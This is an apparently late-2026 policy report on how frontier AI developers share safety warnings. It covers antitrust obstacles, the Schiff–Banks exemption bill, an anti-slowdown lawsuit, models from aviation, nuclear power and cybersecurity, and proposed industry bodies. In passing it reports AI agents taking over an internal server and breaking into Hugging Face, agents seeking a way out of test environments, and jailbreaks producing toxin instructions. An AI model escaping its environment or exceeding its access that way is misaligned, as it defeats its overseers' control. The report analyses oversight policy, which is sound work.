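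The evidence that lawyers prevent contact between engineers is mostly second-hand. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust concerns in off-the-record meetings. It also quotes a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, which predicted that cautious legal teams were "unlikely to allow any significant cooperation or communication between rank and file employees". Since then, the FMF's members have signed their sharing agreement, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models. Lawyers evidently approve contact through formal arrangements, but an engineer who wants to call a counterpart at another company may still have to wait for legal approval.

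Chris Meserole, the FMF's director, has given the most specific account on the record. He testified that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even when discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Bloomberg reported in April that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are exchanging information to detect distillation. If so, Just Security goes too far in concluding that US companies are not working together to stop it. Meserole's distinction between identifying distillation and countering it explains the difference between the two reports. A list of suspicious accounts is technical information, but if three companies agree to cut off the same customer, a court might call that a boycott.

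### How doubt can stop lawful sharing

The risk of a lawsuit can give a company good reason to avoid sharing safety information even when sharing it is lawful. If its lawyers see a 1% chance that warning a competitor will lead to an antitrust suit, and expect to spend $20 million winning it, the warning has an expected cost of $200,000. Most of the benefit goes to the competitor. Felstead makes the same argument without numbers, and concludes that the possibility of an antitrust case may discourage collaboration on safety even if the fear is unfounded.

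Companies can also use doubt about the law as an excuse for silence, since outsiders can't tell whether a company's lawyers feared the Sherman Act or its managers wanted to avoid embarrassment. Just Security calls antitrust fears a central factor but says that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. Antitrust law explains little about the silence before the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI's incident leaders didn't yet understand what their agents were doing. A developer that worries about contacting competitors privately can instead describe an incident publicly, as OpenAI did in July, and competitors can read that description.

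Officials could reduce the doubt by saying clearly what they will not prosecute, and several have partly done so. In April, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, told Semafor that his team was watching AI companies' collaboration but was open to "creative solutions" (*DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). His successor, Stanley Woodward, later suggested that existing law leaves enough room for coordination on safety, pointed to the 2014 cybersecurity statement, and promised a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern.

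Two former enforcers also see no need for an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, said the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC at the time, said there is "no AI exemption from laws already on the books". Both were in charge when their agencies withdrew the guidelines, so they helped create the uncertainty that companies now complain about. Their view may be correct, but companies can't rely on these remarks in court.

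Written guidance would carry more weight. It would still leave two gaps, because it would not bind private plaintiffs or state authorities.

### The lawsuit over a slowdown

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google in federal court in California. They claim that the companies unlawfully agreed to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

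According to the complaint, much of the coordination took place in public on September 12, when Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed Amodei's proposals. Huamani (2026) adds in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs say it began in July. That month, senior employees of several developers signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down and called on the government to support a global effort.

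According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), the plaintiffs object to a private agreement that replaces each company's own responsibility with "collective restraint". They accept that each company may slow down by itself, and they do not object to companies asking the government for regulation or exemptions.

The plaintiffs will probably struggle most to prove that an agreement exists. Altman wrote that he agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised to admit independent evaluators. This shared opinion and promise about his own company don't commit anyone to a date, a model or a limit. Competitors who respond in the same way to the same event have not necessarily agreed on anything. Lehane's remark about several weeks of talks may help the plaintiffs more than the public posts do, since it gives them a reason to demand records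 of what the companies discussed. The plaintiffs would also have to show what subscribers lost. OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer, before Amodei's essay, so a later delay might not have resulted from an agreement.

The suit does not challenge the exchange of jailbreaks or warnings, but it may still discourage that exchange, because a lawyer who has to search messages between competitors for any mention of pace will want fewer such messages. It also confirms that a friendly Justice Department cannot stop customers from suing the companies.

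### What the Schiff–Banks bill would permit

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on July 23, 2026, as S. 5105 and H.R. 9914. It would exempt two kinds of cooperation from the antitrust laws. U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* covers six risks:

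- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or an organisation that one of them controls, steals, distils, develops or uses AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with a probable significant effect on security or public health.
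- AI substantially reduces the ability of its developer, or of others responsible for it, to monitor, control or shut it down.
- AI improves itself or other AI without human direction, and so creates a substantial risk of any of the harms above.
- AI is open to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of those harms or benefits one of the four countries.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face would almost certainly fall under the fourth risk, and a jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon would fall under the second. A method that gets a chatbot to encourage self-harm would probably not qualify, so companies that exchanged it would have to rely on ordinary antitrust law, as they do now. The scope is therefore close to that of the FMF's agreement.

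| | Sharing information or assistance | Delaying or limiting a model together |
|---|---|---|
| Who may do it | Any two or more non-federal organisations | The same |
| Permitted purpose | Only to study, prevent, investigate or reduce a covered risk | Only to reduce covered risks |
| Notice | None | Written notice to the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division beforehand, describing the risk and the restriction |
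| Conduct expressly excluded | Price-fixing, dividing markets, monopolisation, boycotts, exchanging price or cost information | None listed |
| Burden of proof | On the company that claims the exemption | The same |

Despite the word "only", an insubstantial part of the conduct may serve another purpose. Sharing alignment techniques could still be a problem, because if A gives B a training method that stops models from deceiving their users, a plaintiff could say that a better product was a large part of the purpose. A company that receives information must also use it for a covered purpose and have reasonable internal controls against other uses.

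The exemption would be an affirmative defence, so a company that is sued would have to prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exempted purpose. The bill would therefore lower a company's chance of losing a case more than its chance of being sued. In the example above, the company might still spend $20 million to prove that its warning was honest. Unlike agency guidance, however, the exemption would apply in private suits as well as government ones.

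The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) makes the bill's safeguards look stricter than they are. It says that companies must notify the Justice Department before any coordinated action, and it lists price-fixing and boycotts as excluded. The bill itself requires notice only for joint delays and limits, and its list of exclusions applies only to sharing. Companies still could not openly fix prices in the name of a delay, because reducing risk would no longer be their only purpose. But suppose several companies refused to serve a suspected copier. The exclusion of boycotts might prevent them from defending the refusal as sharing, but they might instead defend it as a joint limit on the use of their models.

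The notice requirement is also weak. The companies don't need to get approval or wait for an answer. The bill also sets no maximum length for a delay. The government must keep the notice from the public, so customers might not learn that competitors had agreed to hold back a product. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop the companies if they failed to prove their purpose, or if their plan was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall.

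An earlier version of the bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on July 13, gave the Attorney General more power. It withheld immunity whenever the Attorney General determined that companies were acting in bad faith or "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". The July 23 bill leaves more to the courts. This gives companies more certainty, because a new administration could not cancel their protection simply by taking a different view, but it also makes harmful agreements harder to stop.

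The bill would protect companies only from antitrust claims, not from suits like California's against OpenAI, and it would not require anyone to share information. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI expects companies to "lose the excuse for staying silent" (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026), but they would still have several other excuses not to share. Google is the only frontier developer among the bill's listed supporters.

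### Is the exemption in the defence bill?

By early December 2026 the exemption was not law, and nobody had publicly confirmed that it would be in the final version of the annual defence bill. The accounts from earlier in the year conflict. In late August, PRIA's tracking page, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, still listed S. 5105 only as introduced. In mid-September, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the legislation had become part of the defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, wrote that senators "had secured" the exemption in the bill earlier in the year, although the headline uses only "sought".

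The official record shows less than the September reports. Schiff and Banks filed the July 13 text as an amendment to the Senate's defence bill, and the Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", which left it available for later but did not adopt it. The full Senate had apparently not passed its defence bill by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the version the House had passed with one from the Senate Armed Services Committee. The September reports may therefore describe a draft or a deal among negotiators, which could change before a vote.

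Eastland reported on December 4, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that negotiators expected to release the final package within days. The final text will show whether the package includes the exemption. If it doesn't, and Congress doesn't pass the separate bill before its term ends in January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill. They would have allies in the new Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Whitesides and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican cosponsor, are among the leaders of a new House group on AI safety.

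### Would an exemption protect the largest companies?

Giving his personal opinion, FTC chairman Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He fears that rules would keep new companies out while the exemption let the established ones cooperate. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of Cohere, a smaller developer that competes with the companies making the request, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science council, called the request a pretext for a cartel. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some members of Congress share the concern.

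The bill's supporters reply that it would protect any two organisations, including startups, which have fewer lawyers and do not belong to the FMF. This only partly answers the objection, because Google could still ignore a startup and share warnings only with the other five members. Congress could limit the exemption to groups that admit any developer able to keep the information secure.

The objection is stronger against joint delays than against sharing information. The leading companies gain little power over customers by telling each other about jailbreaks. But if they agree to delay their models, each knows that the others won't overtake it in the meantime. Smaller developers could use that time to catch up, unless new rules also held them back. Ferguson worries about this combination of joint delays and new rules. Congress could avoid most of this dispute by passing the bill's first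 exemption, for sharing information, and considering joint delays separately.

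## What made sharing work in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity?

Airlines, nuclear operators and companies defending themselves against hackers have all found ways to warn their competitors. The Frontier ModelForum recommends that AI developers learn from aviation and nuclear power. Each of those two industries built its main channel for sharing warnings after a fatal or very costly accident that had followed a near miss at another company. Companies that share cybersecurity warnings have an exemption from competition law, similar to the one that the first half of the Schiff–Banks bill would give AI developers.

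### How a report travels through NASA's system

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

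The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. It asked NASA to handle the reports because it knew pilots would hesitate to confide in the body that could punish them, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026) printed a private pilot's report without naming the pilot. While flying up the Californian coast, the pilot called air traffic control four times without an answer, then strayed into controlled airspace at Monterey for about a minute. The pilot blamed a loss of awareness, but also wrote that radio reception in the area had been poor for years and suggested where to put a new transceiver.

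Anyone may file such a report, including controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. To qualify for protection from penalties, they must file within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it. NASA stamps the strip of the form that carries the sender's name and returns it as proof of filing.

At NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), two analysts read each report within five working days and combine reports about the same event. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, an analyst may phone the sender to clarify something until NASA returns the strip containing the sender's contact details. Analysts then remove anything that could identify the people involved, including airline names and revealing flight details (NASA, 2021). They classify the more useful reports under a single taxonomy and put them in a public database. NASA destroys the original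 reports.

When a report describes a fixable hazard, NASA alerts whoever has the authority to fix it. NASA issues a bulletin for urgent hazards and a notice for lesser ones, and discusses some of them with the FAA in a monthly call. A 2023 notice led Los Angeles airport to repaint and enlarge a marking that pilots could misread in bad weather.

### What the protection leaves out

The FAA promises not to use a report, or anything derived from it, to take action against the sender. It can still learn of the violation from another source, such as radar. In that case it may record a violation but will not fine the person or suspend their licence, provided that they filed on time. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) excludes several cases from this waiver:

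- The violation was deliberate.
- It involved a crime or an accident.
- It showed that the person lacked the competence or qualifications for the job.
- The FAA had found the person in violation during the previous five years.

NASA's reporting system protects people who report honest mistakes and near misses. But NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to investigators, with the names still attached. Filing with NASA doesn't replace any report that other rules require.

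In June 2026 NASA received 11,992 reports, nearly half of them from airline and air taxi pilots, and issued 35 alerts. In its 2025 *Supporting Statement*, NASA expected about 126,000 aviation reports a year. Airlines forward about 107,100 of these from their own reporting systems, so most people who report don't have to file twice. The work costs about $3 million a year, or $24 per report.

Voluntary reporting at the company level also helps regulators learn of some events they would otherwise miss. Members of the Air Charter Safety Foundation (2026) filed 760 voluntary reports in the first half of 2026, and 703 were "sole-source", meaning the report was the regulator's only evidence of the event.

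ASRS reports helped produce the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activity during critical parts of a flight. But NASA admits that nobody can count the accidents ASRS has prevented. NASA doesn't verify the reports, and people choose whether to send them, so a rise in reports about drones could mean more drones or more pilots who think drones are worth reporting. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* cautions against statistical claims based on the number of reports alone.

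NASA also cannot make anyone act on an alert. In the same issue as the Monterey report, a controller begged "any entity that cares about safety" to review an approach to Teterboro Airport in New Jersey, where small aircraft cross the path of landing jets. Controllers had complained about the approach for years.

### How nuclear operators came to inspect one another

The March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania also had a precursor. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling water because they misread the reactor's condition. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both plants' reactors, urged the company to give operators clearer instructions. The company had not done so by the time a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators there made the same mistake, and about half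 of the reactor core melted.

A presidential commission led by John Kemeny described this history in October 1979 and called on the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December.

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes staff from other utilities, who know where a plant is likely to cut corners because they run one. The team watches people work, compares what it sees with INPO's standards, and reports to the utility's chief executive. INPO has graded plants from 1, the best, to 5.

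Plants also send INPO reports of events. INPO's analysts circulate those that could recur elsewhere to all members, with recommendations for the most serious. The next inspection team checks whether the plant has carried out those recommendations. A warning system needs this check to get its members to act on the warnings. ASRS doesn't have one and, as far as outsiders can tell, neither does the FMF's channel.

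INPO has no legal power over its members, but peer pressure, insurance and shared liability give them reasons to act on its findings. Joseph Rees's 1994 study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes closed meetings where chief executives learn how their plants compare with the rest, which embarrasses those at the bottom. The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. Federal law also makes all reactor owners share the cost of a major accident once the damage exceeds the plant's own insurance, so each has a financial interest in how well the others run their plants.

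The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can shut a plant down. It accepts INPO's accreditation of training programmes and can see INPO's findings, but INPO's reports stay confidential. In 1992 a federal appeals court upheld the NRC's refusal to release reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. In addition to this private exchange, operators must file public reports with the NRC on events that meet legal criteria, normally within 60 days.

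Peer pressure alone has sometimes failed. By Rees's account, INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result, until the NRC ordered it to shut down in 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the utility's board that management was to blame, and the chief executive and president left in 1988. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten a cavity the size of a football into the reactor's steel lid. The industry had known about that kind of corrosion for years, so a lack of warnings can't explain the failure.

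Unplanned shutdowns at American nuclear plants have fallen sharply since INPO's early years. Regulation also became stricter and operators gained experience over that period, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from INPO. INPO's confidentiality makes this even harder for outsiders to judge.

### How cybersecurity shares warnings

A 1998 US presidential directive encouraged industries to form Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs) to exchange threat information. If a bank finds a fake copy of its login page, it sends the address to the financial sector's ISAC, whose analysts can remove the bank's name and warn other banks. Senders often mark messages with a colour from the Traffic Light Protocol, a shared set of labels. Red restricts a message to its named recipients, amber to people in their organisations who need to know, and green to the wider community. Anyone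 may see a message marked "clear".

Two further standards let companies discuss software flaws without confusion. **CVE** (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which MITRE has run since 1999 with US government funding, gives each publicly known flaw a number. For example, CVE-2021-44228 identifies a flaw in Log4j, a widely used software package. Before CVE, two security products could report the same flaw under different names, so a customer might count it twice.

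**CVSS** (the Common Vulnerability Scoring System) grades a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, which many organisations still use, someone first rates the possible damage to the system's confidentiality (*C*), integrity (*I*) and availability (*A*), each from 0 for no damage to 0.56 for high. If the damage stays within the part of the system that has the flaw,

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)].

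The ease of attack depends on where the attacker must be (*V*), how complex the attack is (*K*), what access rights it needs (*P*) and whether a user must do something (*U*):

exploitability = 8.22 × *V* × *K* × *P* × *U*.

The score is the sum of the two, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. If the impact is 0, the score is also 0.

Suppose an attacker can use a flaw over the internet, easily, without an account or any help from a user, and take over the whole system. The impact is 5.87 and the exploitability 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89, so the score is 9.8, or "critical". If the attacker first needs local access to the machine, *V* falls from 0.85 to 0.55 and the score to 8.4, or "high". Two analysts can still choose different inputs, but they can see which ones they disagree about. CVSS doesn't measure how likely anyone is to use the flaw, so a company that repairs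 flaws strictly by score will spend time on some that nobody attacks.

Both standards depend on staff and funding. The government's contract for CVE nearly ran out in April 2025. NIST used to add context to the listed flaws but now does so for only some of them. Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, attributes this to smaller budgets and fewer staff.

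### Is the 2015 Act in force?

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or with one another. It covers technical details, such as an attacker's network address, and defensive measures. Sharing is voluntary, but companies that share must first remove personal information unrelated to the threat.

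In early December 2026, the Act was in force only until December 11. It had been due to expire in September 2025. It lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown and again in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Congress has since renewed it through temporary spending bills. The House's defence bill would extend it through 2035 and add definitions for AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

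Neither route was secure. On December 1, Congress still had not agreed on funding beyond December 11 (International Business Times UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*), and some lawmakers feared that the defence bill might fail for the first time in decades (Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026)). Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, was the main obstacle to a separate renewal because he wants the bill to restrict government pressure on social media companies.

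The uncertainty seems to have done limited damage so far. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Daniel said he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting or expanding it. His members already trusted one another and had procedures, so they are probably the companies least likely to stop. An unstable law could matter more for AI developers, who are still building such relationships.

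Legal protection has not guaranteed useful exchanges either. Under the Act, the Department of Homeland Security runs an automated service that passes threat indicators between the government and companies. The department's inspector general found in 2020 that few participants contributed anything and that the indicators often lacked the context recipients needed to act on them. A 2024 review found that the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency had stopped contributing.

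### The three systems compared

| | Aviation | Nuclear power | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | NASA, which alerts those who can fix a hazard and publishes selected reports | INPO, which circulates lessons to its members | ISACs, other companies, software makers and the government |
| Protection | The FAA cannot use the report against the sender, and it waives some penalties | Confidentiality | Protection from liability and antitrust claims for threat indicators, while the 2015 Act lasts |
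| Common terms | NASA's analysts classify reports under one taxonomy | INPO's standards and grades | CVE, CVSS and the Traffic Light Protocol |
| Incentive to take part | A waiver for people who could lose their licence | Standing among chief executives, insurance terms and shared accident costs | Early warnings from others |
| Enforcement | None over hazards | Repeat inspections, with the NRC's power to close plants behind them | Usually none beyond an ISAC's own membership rules |

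Nuclear power has the strongest enforcement because someone checks whether plants have acted on the information they receive. Cybersecurity has the most precise common terms but relies heavily on goodwill. Aviation manages with little enforcement over hazards because the waiver gives individuals a reason to report and the airlines' own systems supply most of the information.

### Engineers have different reasons to stay silent

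ASRS takes reports from individuals, while the FMF's channel connects companies. An AI version of ASRS could have been useful at OpenAI in July 2026, when staff found that agents had taken control of an internal server. Any of them could have reported the takeover to a neutral body without waiting for the company's incident leaders to recognize its importance.

But a waiver of FAA penalties appeals to people who need a licence to work, and AI engineers don't have one. They have more reason to fear that their employer will dismiss them or sue them for disclosing trade secrets. NASA's reporting system for railways is a better model on this point, because agreements between rail companies and their regulator protect people who report from discipline at work as well as from fines. However, the companies have to join first, and NASA expects only 4,000 railway reports a year. The railway and aviation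 programmes each cost about $3 million a year, so a railway report costs around $750, about thirty times as much as an aviation report.

A small reporting system for AI would have similarly high costs per report. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among AI security priorities, but sixth in cost-effectiveness. Even so, $3 million is a small sum for companies of this size, and finding neutral staff with the right expertise would be harder than finding the money.

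### Six companies cannot hide in a crowd

NASA can hide a pilot's identity because thousands of crews fly similar aircraft on similar routes. Even then, analysts have to decide case by case how to protect people's identities without losing the safety lesson (NASA, 2021). An FMF member that received an anonymous warning would know it came from one of five companies. If the warning described an ability that only two of those companies' models had, the recipient could guess the sender correctly half the time, and the name of an internal tool would probably identify the sender. Removing enough detail to hide the sender could make the warning useless.

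INPO's approach suits small groups better, because it depends on members keeping what they learn confidential, and peer pressure works best when each member's conduct is easy to notice. But in 1979 most American utilities sold electricity in separate territories, so a utility that learned of another's bad inspection couldn't use it to take that utility's customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, however, sell similar products to the same businesses. Frontier developers also have no mutual insurer like the utilities' and no regulator that can withdraw an operating licence. An AI body that copied INPO's inspections without these supports would have to rely on the chief executives' pride, which was not enough at Peach Bottom.

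### Reports can come before definitions

A pilot who leaves an assigned altitude has broken a clear instruction, and the instruments show by how many feet. AI developers often have no such clear boundary. In the British government's July 2026 test, for example, someone had to decide afterwards which of the models' actions went too far.

Clear definitions matter less for voluntary reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) accepts an account of anything that someone considers worth reporting, and NASA's analysts classify it later, so senders don't have to agree on terms. Definitions matter more when a penalty depends on them, as with the FAA's waiver or a legal duty to report.

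The drawback is that analysts may have to sift through many reports. In aviation, there are 343 reports for each alert. An ASRS report takes a person about half an hour to complete, which discourages trivial ones, but an AI developer could forward thousands of automated alerts a day with almost no effort. An exchange for AI would probably work better if it required a short account from someone who had looked at the event.

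### A number and a patch do not settle a jailbreak

A CVE entry usually says which versions of a program have a flaw, and the maker can release a version that fixes it. Jailbreaks are harder to catalogue and fix. A filter may block one wording and miss the next, and further training can make an attack fail more often without stopping it altogether. A list that gave every wording its own number would soon become unmanageable, but if it numbered only general techniques, a company could not tell from the number whether its own model was safe.

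CVSS also measures the wrong kind of harm for many jailbreaks, because it scores the effect on the attacked system. Suppose a jailbreak makes a chatbot explain how to produce a toxin. The company's data remain secret and intact and its service keeps running, so *C*, *I* and *A* are all 0, which makes the score 0. The Jailbreak Rating Framework avoids this problem because it scores what the attacker gains.

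The 2015 Act has a similar gap. It covers methods of defeating a security control, but defines such controls as protections for an information system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. The Act is therefore more likely to cover a trick that makes an AI agent leak customer files than it is to cover the toxin jailbreak. Daniel thinks one could argue that the present definitions cover much of what AI needs, but he would "absolutely" update them for threats such as distillation attacks.

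Aviation may offer more useful lessons than software security for handling flaws that developers can't fully fix. Nobody can eliminate a pilot's tendency to lose concentration, so the sterile cockpit rule changed pilots' working conditions. AI developers could respond similarly to a warning about agents that leave their test environment. Even if they can't yet train the models not to look for a way out, they could have a second person check the environment's internet connection before every test.

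### When the details are dangerous

NASA can publish accounts of near misses because they rarely help anyone cause a crash. A working jailbreak is more like an unpatched software flaw. Researchers who find such a flaw usually give the software's maker time to prepare a fix before they publish. The secrecy can end once the fix is available, because users can then protect themselves. But if a jailbreak works on several companies' models and has no complete fix, publishing the method might never be safe.

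INPO's reports have stayed within the industry for decades, so permanent confidentiality can work. Outsiders can check the event reports that INPO's members file publicly with the NRC. AI developers could likewise publish what went wrong and restrict the method. But California and New York keep incident reports confidential, so a private exchange between AI developers would have little public record to accompany it.

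## What could a new industry body or exchange add?

By early December 2026, three US developers were planning a standards body, six companies had signed an accord at the White House, and the government had its own plans for exchanging information about AI threats. None of these arrangements yet requires a developer to warn its competitors, but some could fill gaps in the FMF's exchange, which has no agreed definition of an incident and no outside check on whether members send warnings.

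### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis wanted a US-led body to vet frontier models before release and slow the industry if necessary. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokerages regulate themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before Dario Amodei's September 12 essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI publicly confirmed the work three days after the essay, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

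Most other details come from unnamed people quoted in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The companies tentatively call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or in early 2027. A news aggregator claimed that it launched in October, but no participant or established outlet appears to have confirmed this. Hassabis stepped down from running Google's AI work in August. He still chairs Google DeepMind and plans to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

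According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, SAFA's main tasks would be to support outside organisations that test models before release, to write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents, to define how the developers' voluntary commitments should work in practice, and to set qualifications for independent auditors.

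SAFA's work on commitments could matter as much as its work on incidents. It could turn the vague 2023 promise to share information into a rule that a developer must warn the others within, say, five days of finding that an agent has left its test environment. An auditor could then check whether the developer had followed the rule.

FINRA can enforce its rules because the law requires most US brokerages that deal with the public to join, and a firm it expels can no longer do that business. Members pay fees, and FINRA inspects their records and can fine them or bar individuals from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

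SAFA would have no such backing under the current plan. If it fined a developer $10 million for hiding an incident, the developer could resign and keep selling its models. The founders could sign contracts that make fines binding, and large customers or insurers could refuse to deal with non-members, but nobody has announced either. Stan notes that SAFA's enforcement powers are still undefined.

According to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, the companies originally wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Officials then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to reach agreement within the industry before the government got involved. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The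 U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration could soon converge on a FINRA-style regulator. Some company representatives still hope for a formal link to the government later.

SAFA's relation to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is also unsettled. Some members of the working group think CAISI lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly and want SAFA to run further tests. Two testers might catch more problems than one, but they would compete for the few people who can do the work. The government has access to classified knowledge of weapons, so CAISI is probably the better place for those tests. SAFA could then concentrate on getting competitors to accept one reporting form and one standard for auditors, which CAISI can't easily do alone.

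There are few independent experts, as the names under discussion show. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, though 李 cautions that the working group had not approached everyone on its lists. Barnes would need to stay out of decisions on auditors' qualifications because METR evaluates the companies that SAFA would oversee, and Christiano would need to stay out of any case about OpenAI.

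### What the White House Accord adds

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, brings in an outside auditor or evaluator, and has an independent board committee oversee the rest. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards and best practices, which might later become law.

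All four layers operate within a single company. In published accounts of the Accord, competitors' only contact is through regular meetings on standards, with no mention of warnings about particular incidents. The Accord is only 308 words long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026), and is not legally enforceable. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also names no common auditor or single testing method.

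The signatories have since agreed on dates. After they met with the president's AI task force on December 3, the White House said they would form their internal teams and hire external auditors by December 31. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and their board committees will aim to meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as happened in the 2026 break-ins.

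If the companies keep to the timetable, they will have hired auditors before SAFA has said what qualifies someone to be one. One company could hire an auditor who examines its logs while another hires one who only reads its policies, and both would have met the deadline. Each auditor also has a commercial reason to avoid offending the company that hired it. SAFA's qualifications could set a minimum standard for the work, but they wouldn't remove that incentive.

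David Robinson, who recently left OpenAI's safety team, called the Accord "no substitute for hard law". He told the Los Angeles Times that it leaves the companies a lot of freedom when new generations of models are only weeks apart. Internal teams also depend on staff who feel able to report problems. In the same week, three researchers gave their side of a dispute with OpenAI, saying that it had fired them and writing that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work".

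The Accord has also made the vocabulary less clear. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that the Accord uses the term for AI broadly because President Trump prefers it. He has also told federal agencies to use the term and given them 60 days to propose a definition. A developer that now reports a "super intelligence incident" to an agency could mean an incident involving almost any kind of AI.

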